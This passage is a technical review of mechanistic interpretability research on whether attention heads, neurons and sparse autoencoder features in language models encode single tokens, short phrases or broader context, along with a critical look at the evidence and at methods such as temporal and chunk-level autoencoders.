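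The heads would therefore copy something context-sensitive, because the tokens of "cardinals" are the same each time. But a handful of prompts can't show how the model arrives at the right sense. A weighted count of nearby words such as "pope" or "baseball" could be enough to determine it.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), Feucht, Wallace and Bau tested the same method on analogies. For example, the vector for "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should be closest to the one for "Beijing". With L built from 80 concept heads of Llama-2-7b, the nearest vector was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unaltered vectors. A matrix built from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Context also mattered, as analogies about currencies came out much worse without an introductory phrase like "You will have to pay in",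 perhaps because a word like "real" isn't recognisable as a currency by itself.

### From words to sentences

The double dissociation concerns single words and names. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied how models translate whole sentences between English and ten other languages. They gave the models five example translations and corrupted them in two ways, either putting the translations in the wrong languages or replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then looked for heads whose normal output repaired the prediction.

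Mostly different heads mattered for the language and for the match in meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for each purpose had a Jaccard index of 0.13 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). Since the two sets are the same size, they share about 23% of their heads, which is a small overlap but more than the roughly 5% expected for random sets.

When the model translated from English, removing 1% of the heads for language made it mix several languages. Removing the heads for meaning made it decline more gradually, and it often repeated the source sentence. For translation into English, the heads for meaning mattered more, probably because English is the model's default. Removing random heads did much less damage.

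But the heads for meaning do not necessarily carry the meaning of a sentence. Lasnier and colleagues averaged the outputs of these heads over many prompts, did the same for the heads for language, and added the averages to a prompt without instructions. The model then translated about as well as it does when told to. An average over many sentences can't contain the meaning of any one of them, so it must convey something like the instruction to preserve the meaning. These averages also worked across language pairs, except for poorly learned languages such as Wolof. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026), six to eight of the top ten heads for translation from English were the same for every target language tested, but these heads were also selected for carrying the task.

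Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, came closer to testing content. They kept the examples and the languages fixed and changed only the sentence to translate. A head scored highly if its output made the correct translation more likely when the model had read the matching sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, several heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56 ordered pairs of eight languages, and their effects were nearly always in the same direction. The effects were several times smaller when the model only had to copy a sentence in its original language.

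Brinton and colleagues then removed ten of these heads. This reduced translation quality about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers. The model also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice questions that involve no translation, though its judgements of grammar worsened less. The researchers conclude that translation reuses machinery for general language tasks.

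This shows damage in only one direction, so these ten heads could simply be important for most tasks. Ruling that out would require another set of heads whose removal harms the questions and spares translation. The ten heads' sensitivity to the source sentence also doesn't mean that they represent its full meaning, since the meanings of a few key words could be enough to favour one translation over an unrelated one.

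### Who is "he"?

Context often determines which of several earlier words a head should copy. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used short texts in which a technician is "he" and a customer is "she", and asked models for the pronoun in a further sentence about the technician. A model that repeats the latest pronoun answers incorrectly when the customer is mentioned after the technician.

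Researchers looked for attention heads that carry the pronoun referring to the technician, then tested those heads by setting their outputs to zero on 50 new texts.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
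| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The models chose between "he", "she" and "they", so an accuracy of 0.16 is worse than guessing. Something else in the two smallest models, perhaps the copying of the latest pronoun, must have favoured a wrong answer. Heads that repeat the latest pronoun were harder to isolate. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, lowering accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44 required removing 72 of them. In Qwen, removing a single such head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, which suggests that the two kinds of copying compete.

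Trinley and colleagues describe this as a concept route and a token route, after Feucht and colleagues. But the model copies a one-token pronoun either way, so the experiment tests whether a head selects the right person more than whether it copies a meaning. In the sample text for the concept route, the technician's pronoun is also the first one, so a head that always copied the first pronoun would pass. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that the choice of what to copy can depend on both context and wording. Induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b attended to a repeated item in one context but not in a control, and most strongly when the wording of two sentences matched.

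## How many components detect only a token or a short phrase?

Researchers chose most of the components described so far because they seemed to respond to something interesting, so these components are a poor guide to the typical neuron or feature. Several groups have counted the components that respond to a token or a short phrase, and their estimates range from well under 1% to more than three quarters.

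### Neurons for a handful of tokens

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, made one of the first such counts using OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. An OPT neuron outputs exactly zero when its total input is negative, so it is either active or inactive at each token. They recorded which neurons were active at each of over 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, online discussions, mathematics and code.

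By one definition, a neuron is a token detector if there is a set of at most five tokens for which two things hold: the neuron is active on at least 95% of their occurrences, and at least 95% of its activity falls on them. The neuron for "return" in Go code would fail the first condition because it is inactive on "return" in other programming languages.

Larger models have more token detectors, and the largest has 5,351. Most of them respond to variants of a single word that differ in capitalisation or ending. They make up only 0.2% of the model's roughly 2.4 million neurons (64 layers of 36,864). They are concentrated in the early layers, where many other neurons were never active (over 70% in some layers), so their share of the active neurons there is higher.

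In most OPT models, unlike in Pythia, even first-layer neurons receive information about earlier tokens, so if one detects a token regardless of what came before it, that must be a result of training. But Voita and colleagues recorded only whether a neuron was active, and the strength of its activation could still depend on context.

For over 80% of the token detectors, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream points away from the tokens that activate it. These neurons therefore seem to cancel some of the information about the current token. Some neurons also detect sequences of three tokens, under a looser limit of 50 sequences per neuron. The number of sequences these neurons cover jumps at a model size of 30 billion parameters.

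### How three ambiguous neurons identify one phrase

A count of single neurons misses any phrase that a model detects with several neurons at once, as Pythia does with three neurons for "social security". The table uses invented activations to show how the sum of the three can identify the phrase even though no single neuron can.

| Phrase ending at the current token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
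|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| "prime factors" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "living room" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "magnetic field" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each neuron is most active on a wrong phrase, so no threshold on a single neuron would isolate "social security", but a threshold of 5 on the sum of their activations does. This works because the other phrases activate different neurons and only one two-token phrase can end at any given token. If "prime factors" and "living room" could both end at the same token, their activations would also add up to 6.

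Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes phrases especially suitable for shared neurons. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion possible sets of three, but a model can use only a small fraction of them before overlapping sets become hard to tell apart.

They also looked for signs of this scheme in the weights. In an idealised version, a neuron needs large input weights and a large negative constant. The constant keeps the neuron inactive when only one of the two words is present, while the weights activate it strongly when both are. Across the Pythia models, this combination was strongest in roughly the first quarter of the layers. The evidence is indirect, since neurons might have such weights for other reasons, but it suggests that combining tokens into phrases is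 a major function of the early layers. A model therefore detects far more phrases than it has neurons devoted to a single phrase.

### Why sparse autoencoders store tokens

An SAE can give "social security" a feature of its own, because a feature's direction can combine several neurons. But the way SAEs are trained also favours features for common tokens. Training minimises the reconstruction error averaged over all positions in the text. If a feature is active at a share p of the positions and reduces the squared error there by Δ, it lowers the average error by

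p · Δ

Suppose that one token makes up 1% of the text and a certain topic 0.01%, and that a feature for either would reduce the error by 10 where it is active. The token feature would lower the average error by 0.1 and the topic feature by 0.001. The SAE has a limited number of features, and it gains 100 times as much by using one on the token.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) propose this explanation in *Tokenized SAEs* for the many token features they found in GPT-2 Small. In a large collection of web text, some short n-grams were over a million times more frequent than an arbitrary one. The SAEs also reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones, as we would expect if they had memorised the common ones.

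The explanation also requires that the activation at a position depends heavily on the last token. To test this, Dooms and Wilhelm ran each model on each token preceded only by the start-of-text marker and stored the resulting vectors. They compared these vectors with the activations at the end of 38,000 longer prompts. In every model and layer they tested, the activation was very similar to at least one stored vector, and the vector for the last token was often nearly the closest.

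Ranking the stored vectors by their similarity to an activation is more informative than high similarity alone, because the activations in a layer often share a large component. In over 20% of the prompts, the closest stored vector belonged to the last token or a near-identical variant. This held even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. In many prompts, though, the context had moved the activation closer to some other token's vector. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the activation well.

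For a widely used set of SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In layer 8 (of layers 0 to 11), 76% of the features are active on at least one token when it stands alone. For 39% of these features, the token that activates the feature most strongly on its own also predicts what activates it in longer text. For 66%, at least one of the tokens does. These are about 30% and 50% of all the features in the layer.

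The 76% is probably an overestimate of the share of token features. A feature for French would also be active on "avec" alone, since that word is the only evidence, but it might be inactive when "avec" appears in an English sentence. The other 24% are more informative, since no single token is enough to activate them. A minority of the layer's features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that these features had more interesting meanings.

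### A separate table for tokens

If common tokens crowd out other features, storing the tokens elsewhere should free up the dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore add a lookup table with one vector T(x) for each token x:

h ≈ T(x) + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The table starts from the vectors the model produces for each token alone, and training then adjusts them. The SAE adds T(x) without using any of its features, so the features mainly need to reconstruct what the surrounding text contributes.

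In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these Tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features. The share of features strongly active on any single token fell below 5%. The table also helped in the later layers of a larger model, Pythia 1.4B. Replacing the layer 20 activations with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 15.5%, compared with 12.1% for a Tokenized SAE. Both SAEs had received relatively little training.

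Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each SAE without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. On a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. They warn that the samples are small.

Most of the new features still seem fairly local. Among the first 25 features of one Tokenized SAE, only one responded to the overall theme of a text (film plots). Others responded to parts of words, to phrases like "found that" and "shown that", or to a number followed by "feet" or "metres". Removing single tokens from the dictionary mostly made room for short n-grams. Other researchers have designed SAEs specifically to capture longer contexts.

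### Features from models that have learned nothing

If token features come largely from the statistics of text, they should also appear in an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They also tried randomising everything except the trained embeddings, and using the models' weights from before training.

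As a control, they gave every token in the trained model a new random embedding each time it appeared, so two occurrences of "papers" had nothing in common for an SAE to detect.

To score the features, another language model described each one from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens in other texts. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect discrimination. For the larger models, SAEs trained on a version with random weights scored about as well as those trained on the real model, while the control scored close to 0.5. For the smallest model, SAEs trained on the real model scored better.

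Features can be easy to describe and predict even when a model's weights are random, because random weights still turn the same embedding into similar activations each time. One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and sports shoes. Another, from a model with random weights but trained embeddings, was active on "lat" in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". Neither model had learned anything about language beyond what its embeddings may contain.

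This is a problem for the score more than for SAEs in general. *SAEBench* (2025) made a similar comparison on Pythia 1B. The description scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, but its SAEs did much better on most tests with labelled data, such as predicting a label from a few features. Heap and colleagues likewise say that SAEs may find much more in trained models than in random ones, but the average description score doesn't show it.

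### How widely an activation spreads over tokens

A second measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated it most and added up its activation on each token. Let p(t) be token t's share of the total. The token entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t), summed over the tokens t

This is the formula Kargaran and colleagues used for programming languages, applied to tokens instead. A feature's entropy is higher when its activation is spread more evenly over different tokens.

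In trained models, the average entropy rose with depth, so later features tended to cover more tokens. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise this way. This is good evidence that the spread over tokens comes from training, not just from having more layers.

But high entropy alone doesn't mean that a feature represents a property of the text. The control had the highest entropy throughout because its features were active on many unrelated tokens. In the random versions of Pythia 6.9B, features with higher entropy also had less accurate descriptions. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still easy to describe, which makes them the best candidates for abstract features.

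Entropy also doesn't account for the surrounding text. A feature that activates only on "return" in Go code has an entropy of 0, even though it is context-sensitive. If a feature activates on each of the twenty tokens after "river", its entropy is high, although that one word is enough to activate it.

One feature from layer 8 of the trained model shows why it helps to check the neighbouring words too. Its automatic description mentions nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development and business. In all three examples that Heap and colleagues print, it is active on "Development" directly after "Economic". The feature may detect only that phrase, despite its much broader label, but three examples are too few to tell.

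### Features for a single word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use a much stricter definition of a token feature. They examined 3.9 million SAE features from six models and took the 20 strongest entries in each feature's list of activating tokens. With v₁ and v₂ as the two highest activations, they computed

gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

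To count as single-token, a feature must have a gap of at least 0.3, its top token must be a complete word, and one word and its variants must fill at least 60% of the 20 places. One feature that passed is for "follow", and its top tokens include "follows", "followed" and "following".

In GPT-2 Small, 364 of the 294,912 features across all twelve layers met these criteria, or 0.12%. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divided the 364 by the 24,576 features of a single layer. The first layer contains 331 of the 364, which is 1.35% of that layer's features.

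Even the 1.35% figure understates how many features in that layer depend on tokens. The first of these SAEs takes as input the residual stream before any attention has taken place, so all of its features must depend only on the current token and its position. The test misses most of them because it identifies features dominated by one word and leaves out those that respond to a whole list of words.

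### Does the share fall in larger models?

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features become rarer as models grow, from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. The first figure uses the wrong denominator, and the second is also difficult to interpret because they report 0.50% for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B alone. If both Gemma 2 2B percentages came from the same test and used the width of one layer as the denominator, the whole model's 0.47% could not be lower than the first layer's 0.50%.

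The 0.50% corresponds to 82 features that Cho and colleagues found with a second test, which compares a feature's direction with the embedding of every token and selects the feature if one token matches much more closely than any other. The same test selects 76 features, or 0.46%, in the first layer of Gemma 2 9B, whereas the reported decline uses a figure of 0.01%. Over all layers, the test selects 0.62% of the features in the smaller Gemma model and 0.55% in the larger one.

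That is hardly a decline, but the second test isn't suited to finding one, because it selects at most about 1% of a layer's features, however many token features the layer has.

The number of features in each SAE could also explain part of any difference between the models. The GPT-2 SAEs have 24,576 features per layer for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while the Gemma SAEs have 16,384 for about 256,000. In GPT-2, increasing the number of features from 4 to 32 times the width of the residual stream raised the reported share of single-token features from 0.8% to 1.48%. So we can't tell from these numbers whether larger models rely less on features for single tokens.

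### Removing a single-token feature

The ablation results are clearer. At each position where a feature was active, Cho and colleagues subtracted its contribution z · d from the residual stream. They then measured the change in the next-token score, or logit, of the feature's own word. For comparison, they removed other features with similar activation strength.

They did this in every layer for seven combinations of model and SAE, using features selected by the second test. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the comparison features. The weakest results came from one set of SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, where this was true in only 9 of 26 layers.

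Many of these effects are very small. In six of the seven combinations, the median drop was between 0.002 and 0.027 logits, which lowers the odds of the word by less than 3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%. The effect tends to grow with depth. With one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter.

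Some of the effect may come from how the researchers chose the features. The second test selects directions that resemble a word's embedding. The Gemma models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so removing such a direction will tend to lower that word's score. Cho and colleagues therefore compared single-token features with the most similar directions among the remaining features. The single-token features had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine tests, but the comparison features sometimes had a large effect too. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average drop was 1.9 for the single-token features and 1.3 for the comparison features.

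The ablations support the claim that these features carry information about a particular word. They don't show that the features ignore context, because Cho and colleagues averaged the effect over everywhere a feature was active. Cho and colleagues also measured the score of one word rather than the overall prediction error, so the model may predict the text equally well without the feature.

### Why the estimates differ so much

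Two other works on SAEs give much higher figures for features with limited or superficial meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that ranked highest for reasoning text. Depending on the model, layer and texts, 30% to 78% of these features had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, drew 1,000 features at random from an SAE for Qwen3.5-9B and found that only 17.2% passed a blinded test. A feature passed if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a stable meaning or function, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain its activity.

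| Components | Criterion | Share that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| All SAE features in GPT-2 Small | One complete word dominates the strongest activations | 0.12% |
| All neurons in OPT-66B | At most five tokens reliably activate the neuron and account for nearly all its activity | 0.2% |
| SAE features ranked highest for reasoning text | 30 tokens account for more than half of the activation | 30–78% |
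| SAE features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small | At least one token activates the feature by itself | 76% |
| Random SAE features in layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B | The feature fails a test for high-level meaning | 82.8% |

The count depends more on the criterion than on the model. Dooms and Wilhelm studied the same SAE as Cho and colleagues, in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Of its 24,576 features, 76% needed only a single token to activate, but only one met the strict definition of a single-token feature. Dooms and Wilhelm also inspected the first 21 features by hand and classified nine as features for one token or its variants, including "told" and "example".

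The strict definition can miss such features because it requires a gap. A feature with the same activation on "recipe" and "recipes" has a gap of 0, so it fails. The definition also excludes many candidates by requiring a complete word. Dropping that requirement raises the count for GPT-2 from 364 to 4,227, and slightly lowering the thresholds as well raises it to 7,171, which is still only 2.4% of all features. Most of the disagreement remains because one test checks whether any token is enough to activate a feature, while the other checks whether a single word dominates its activity.

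The highest figure in the table is the share of features that fail the test of Wang and colleagues. It doesn't estimate the share of token detectors, because a feature also fails if the texts that activate it have nothing stable in common. The share that pass, 17.2%, is more useful as a rough estimate of how many features in a recent model have a meaning that a fixed phrase or other surface rule can't explain. But the test uses naturally occurring texts, so some of the features that pass could still be weighted word counts.

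All of these counts also weight every feature equally, however much it contributes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, differing only in their random starting point, on layer 7 of GPT-2. Many features were stable, reappearing in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group was unstable, reappearing in almost none. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features.

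The unstable features contributed little. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. A simple count can therefore exaggerate the importance of features for word fragments and punctuation. This argument doesn't apply to features for whole words, because many of the stable features also respond to a single word or a few close synonyms.

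## Are token-bound features a fact about the model or about the method?

The high counts of token features have two possible explanations. A language model may hold little information at each position beyond the current token and its close neighbours, in which case an SAE with mostly token features describes it correctly. Or the model may hold plenty of information about the whole text, and standard SAEs miss it because their training treats each token's activation as independent of its neighbours. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) describe both explanations and favour the second. They and several other groups have built SAEs that take neighbouring tokens or whole passages into account, to see whether different features appear.

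### What the training loss ignores

A standard SAE computes its features from the activation at a single position. It can still find features for context, because attention has already brought information about earlier tokens into that activation. The limitation lies in the training loss, which is a plain sum over positions:

loss = Σ ( ‖h(t) − Dz(t)‖² + λR(z(t)) ), summed over positions t

Here D is the dictionary, z(t) holds the feature activations at position t, and R is the penalty that keeps most of them at zero. Shuffling all the positions of all the training texts would leave this sum unchanged. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, put the point in Bayesian terms. Minimising the loss amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent draws from one distribution:

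P(z(1), …, z(T)) ∝ exp(−λR(z(1))) · … · exp(−λR(z(T)))

Text doesn't behave like this, since a passage that is in French at one word is almost certainly still in French at the next.

Activations don't behave like this either. Lubana and colleagues found that, in two language models, up to 80% of an activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. For comparison, 500 random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B would account for about 22% of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction. The activations also varied in more independent directions later in a text, while an artificial signal with constant statistics showed almost no such growth.

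If an SAE keeps only a fixed number of features at each token, a feature that describes the whole text has to be among the strongest at every token to stay active. Suppose the SAE keeps the 20 strongest, and one feature represents biology. In a biology text, that feature might rank 12th at "the", where there is little else to describe, and be active. At a rare technical term it might rank 25th and be inactive, even if the model's activation contains just as much information about biology. The feature would then switch on and off through the text for no apparent reason.

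### Text-level features in ordinary SAEs

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs are commonly active at scattered positions in a text and don't vary smoothly. A feature labelled "biology" may therefore be inactive on most tokens in a biology text.

To find out whether the information disappears along with the feature, we can look at the activation itself. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, projected the activation onto a feature's direction and followed this projection p after the feature had been active:

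R(τ) = ( E[p(t+τ) | active at t] − E[p] ) / ( E[p(t) | active at t] − E[p] )

If the projection averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature is active and 2 twenty tokens later, then R(20) is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 1/4. In ordinary SAEs for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, R fell more slowly in natural documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents. Some of the signal therefore depends on the document and outlasts the token that activated the feature.

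This result fits the second explanation, but it doesn't show that the model retains the topic from earlier text. Words like "cell" recur throughout a biology text, and each occurrence could renew the signal. Mixing sentences from different documents removes both these recurring words and any retained information about the topic, so the control can't separate their effects.

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) directly measures how much correlation between consecutive video frames an SAE loses. The correlation was 0.435 for a vision model's activations and 0.277 for the SAE features computed from them. Training the SAE to make consecutive frames agree raised the features' correlation only to 0.299, which recovers about a seventh of the loss.

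Some features of ordinary SAEs do stay active over long stretches. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. These dense features had been suspected of being training artefacts. Many of them come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair represents one line in the residual stream.

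In the middle layers, some of these pairs seem to follow the main subject of a text. In layer 12, features 7541 and 2009 alternated between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one member of a pair and had another language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For features 7541 and 2009, the judge found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. The other ten pairs they list show the same contrast.

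Such a pair is highly context-sensitive but has no fixed topic to label. Sun and colleagues suggest that it works like a register, holding whatever subject is current. They also concede that it may encode a general property that is hard to describe.

To test whether dense features are artefacts, researchers removed the space these features span from the activations of layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of other features had no such effect. This shows that dense features in that layer reflect something in the activations. The pairs that follow the subject are in layers 12 to 17, so the test doesn't cover them directly.

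### Rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens

Temporal SAEs, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, divide the dictionary in two. The first 20% of the features are "high-level" and the rest "low-level". The high-level features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the low-level ones supply what is missing. The training loss is

L = L(high-level features only) + L(all features) + α · L(contrast)

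with α = 1. The first two terms are reconstruction errors. For the third, let z(i, t) be the high-level activations at token t of text i, and let s be cosine similarity. For a batch of N texts,

L(contrast) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( exp s(z(i, t), z(i, t−1)) / Σⱼ exp s(z(i, t), z(j, t−1)) ) + the same term with the two tokens' roles exchanged

The loss is low when neighbouring tokens of one text have similar high-level activations and tokens of different texts don't. For example, with two texts, if a token's similarity is 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the other text, the first term of the loss is 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, it is 0.69. Features that are equally active everywhere therefore don't lower the loss, although they would be perfectly smooth.

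Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and an average of 20 active per token. Their comparisons included a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active features in a batch, and a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same two groups but no reward for agreement. To measure smoothness, they divided each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens by the change in the model's activation, so lower values mean smoother features.

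| SAE for Gemma 2 2B | High-level group | Low-level group | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Matryoshka | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| BatchTopK | | | 0.13 |

Overall, the features are hardly smoother than those of an ordinary SAE. The reward mostly sorted them, putting smooth ones in the first group and fluctuating ones in the second. Reconstruction explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK, and automatic descriptions of the features were about as accurate.

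Bhalla and colleagues used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, to test whether features were "semantic". Probes on a few features predicted the exam's subject from the last 20 tokens of a question. Other probes predicted which question a token came from ("context") and the token's part of speech ("syntax"). The Temporal SAEs did clearly better than ordinary SAEs on subject and context, and about equally well on syntax.

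But "semantic" here means that a feature helps tell European history from professional medicine, and a count of typical words could do that too. The result also depends on which tokens the method compares. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the preceding token with a random one from the recent context, performance in Pythia rose by 0.11 on context, fell by 0.10 on syntax, and barely changed on subject.

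### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues divide each activation into a part that follows from the earlier ones and a part that is new:

h(t) = D · z_p(t) + D · z_n(t)

An attention layer computes the predictable code z_p(t) from the earlier activations, with the current activation as the query. An ordinary SAE encoder then computes the new code z_n(t) from the remainder, h(t) − D · z_p(t). Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on z_n alone, so the predictable code can have any number of active features. Lubana and colleagues call the method Temporal Feature Analysis, but the conference version of their paper, *Priors in time* (2026), uses the name "Temporal SAE", which is easily confused with the method of Bhalla and colleagues.

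They trained it on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. On web text, it explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part had about 80% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the new part. This suggests that much of the predictable part varies little.

To see what each code captures, Lubana and colleagues split the activations along a text into two parts of equal energy, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. They then used CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between tokens.

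| Code | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Ordinary SAEs thus favour the fast half but also capture some of the slow one.

Lubana and colleagues tested whether the codes capture meaning by checking whether they follow the structure of a text. In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear boundaries between events, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event than when they came from different events. Ordinary SAE codes differed little in this way. However, tokens from the same event are also close together in the text, so a running average of recent activations would show a similar pattern.

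A second test uses sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 of them with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the subject's and verb's codes was nearly the same in both versions for the predictable part, but changed a lot for ordinary SAEs. They take this as a sign that the predictable part keeps both readings open. But a code that barely responds to the current words would produce the same result.

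In the third test, Gemma's input was a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were arbitrary words, such as "apple" and "car". After enough steps, Gemma predicts words that neighbour the current one on the graph. Only the predictable codes reproduced the shape of the whole graph. Averaging could again be part of the reason, because neighbouring nodes appear close together in a random walk.

The experiment also included an intervention, which is harder to dismiss. Lubana and colleagues replaced the representation of the last token with that of another node. When they used the predictable part for this edit, the model's predictions changed as the graph required for four of the nine nodes, but the edit failed with every other code.

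### Encoding a whole passage

Wang and colleagues, whose blinded test rated 17.2% of an ordinary SAE's features as high-level, built their own SAEs for chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They average the activations over a chunk A to get μ(A) and encode only this average. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average itself. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk B in the same document:

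L(cross) = ½ ( ‖f(μ(A)) − μ(B)‖² + ‖f(μ(B)) − μ(A)‖² )

Here f stands for encoding and decoding, and another term keeps features from going permanently unused. The model processes the two chunks separately, so details of A help only if they predict something about B. A third version combines both tasks.

All the SAEs were trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features and the same billion tokens. In the blinded test, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features passed, twice the share for the ordinary SAE. For the Temporal SAE, the share was 16.8%. This is weak evidence against Temporal SAEs, because the reward for agreement applies to only a fifth of their features. Doubling the share of high-level features within that fifth would raise the total by about three points.

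Cross-Chunk was best at finding the other chunk from the same document among 749 candidates. It ranked the right one in its top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. The two chunks shared at most a tenth of their words, which rules out simple word matching. But chunks with related words, such as "lava" in one and "eruptions" in the other, would still pass this filter, and Cross-Chunk had trained on almost exactly this task.

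Wang and colleagues also tested features for reasoning on rewritten passages. For backtracking, where a writer revises an earlier plan, they kept the revision but removed the usual cue words. A Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of these passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the rewriting removed words that had activated the token-level features. The result is good evidence that the Mean-Chunk feature doesn't need those words, but weaker evidence of how much better it is than the token-level features.

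Der and colleagues average over a full turn. They trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a million chats and had Claude summarise 2,000 other turns under 24 headings in five categories, including content, form and voice. Given two lists of feature descriptions, a judge model chose the one that covered the summary better. The turn-averaged features won 87.9% of their comparisons. But averaging keeps the general character of a turn and loses the details that identify it, so when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten by its features, the turn-averaged SAE scored 73.9%, while ordinary SAEs scored up to 95.0%.

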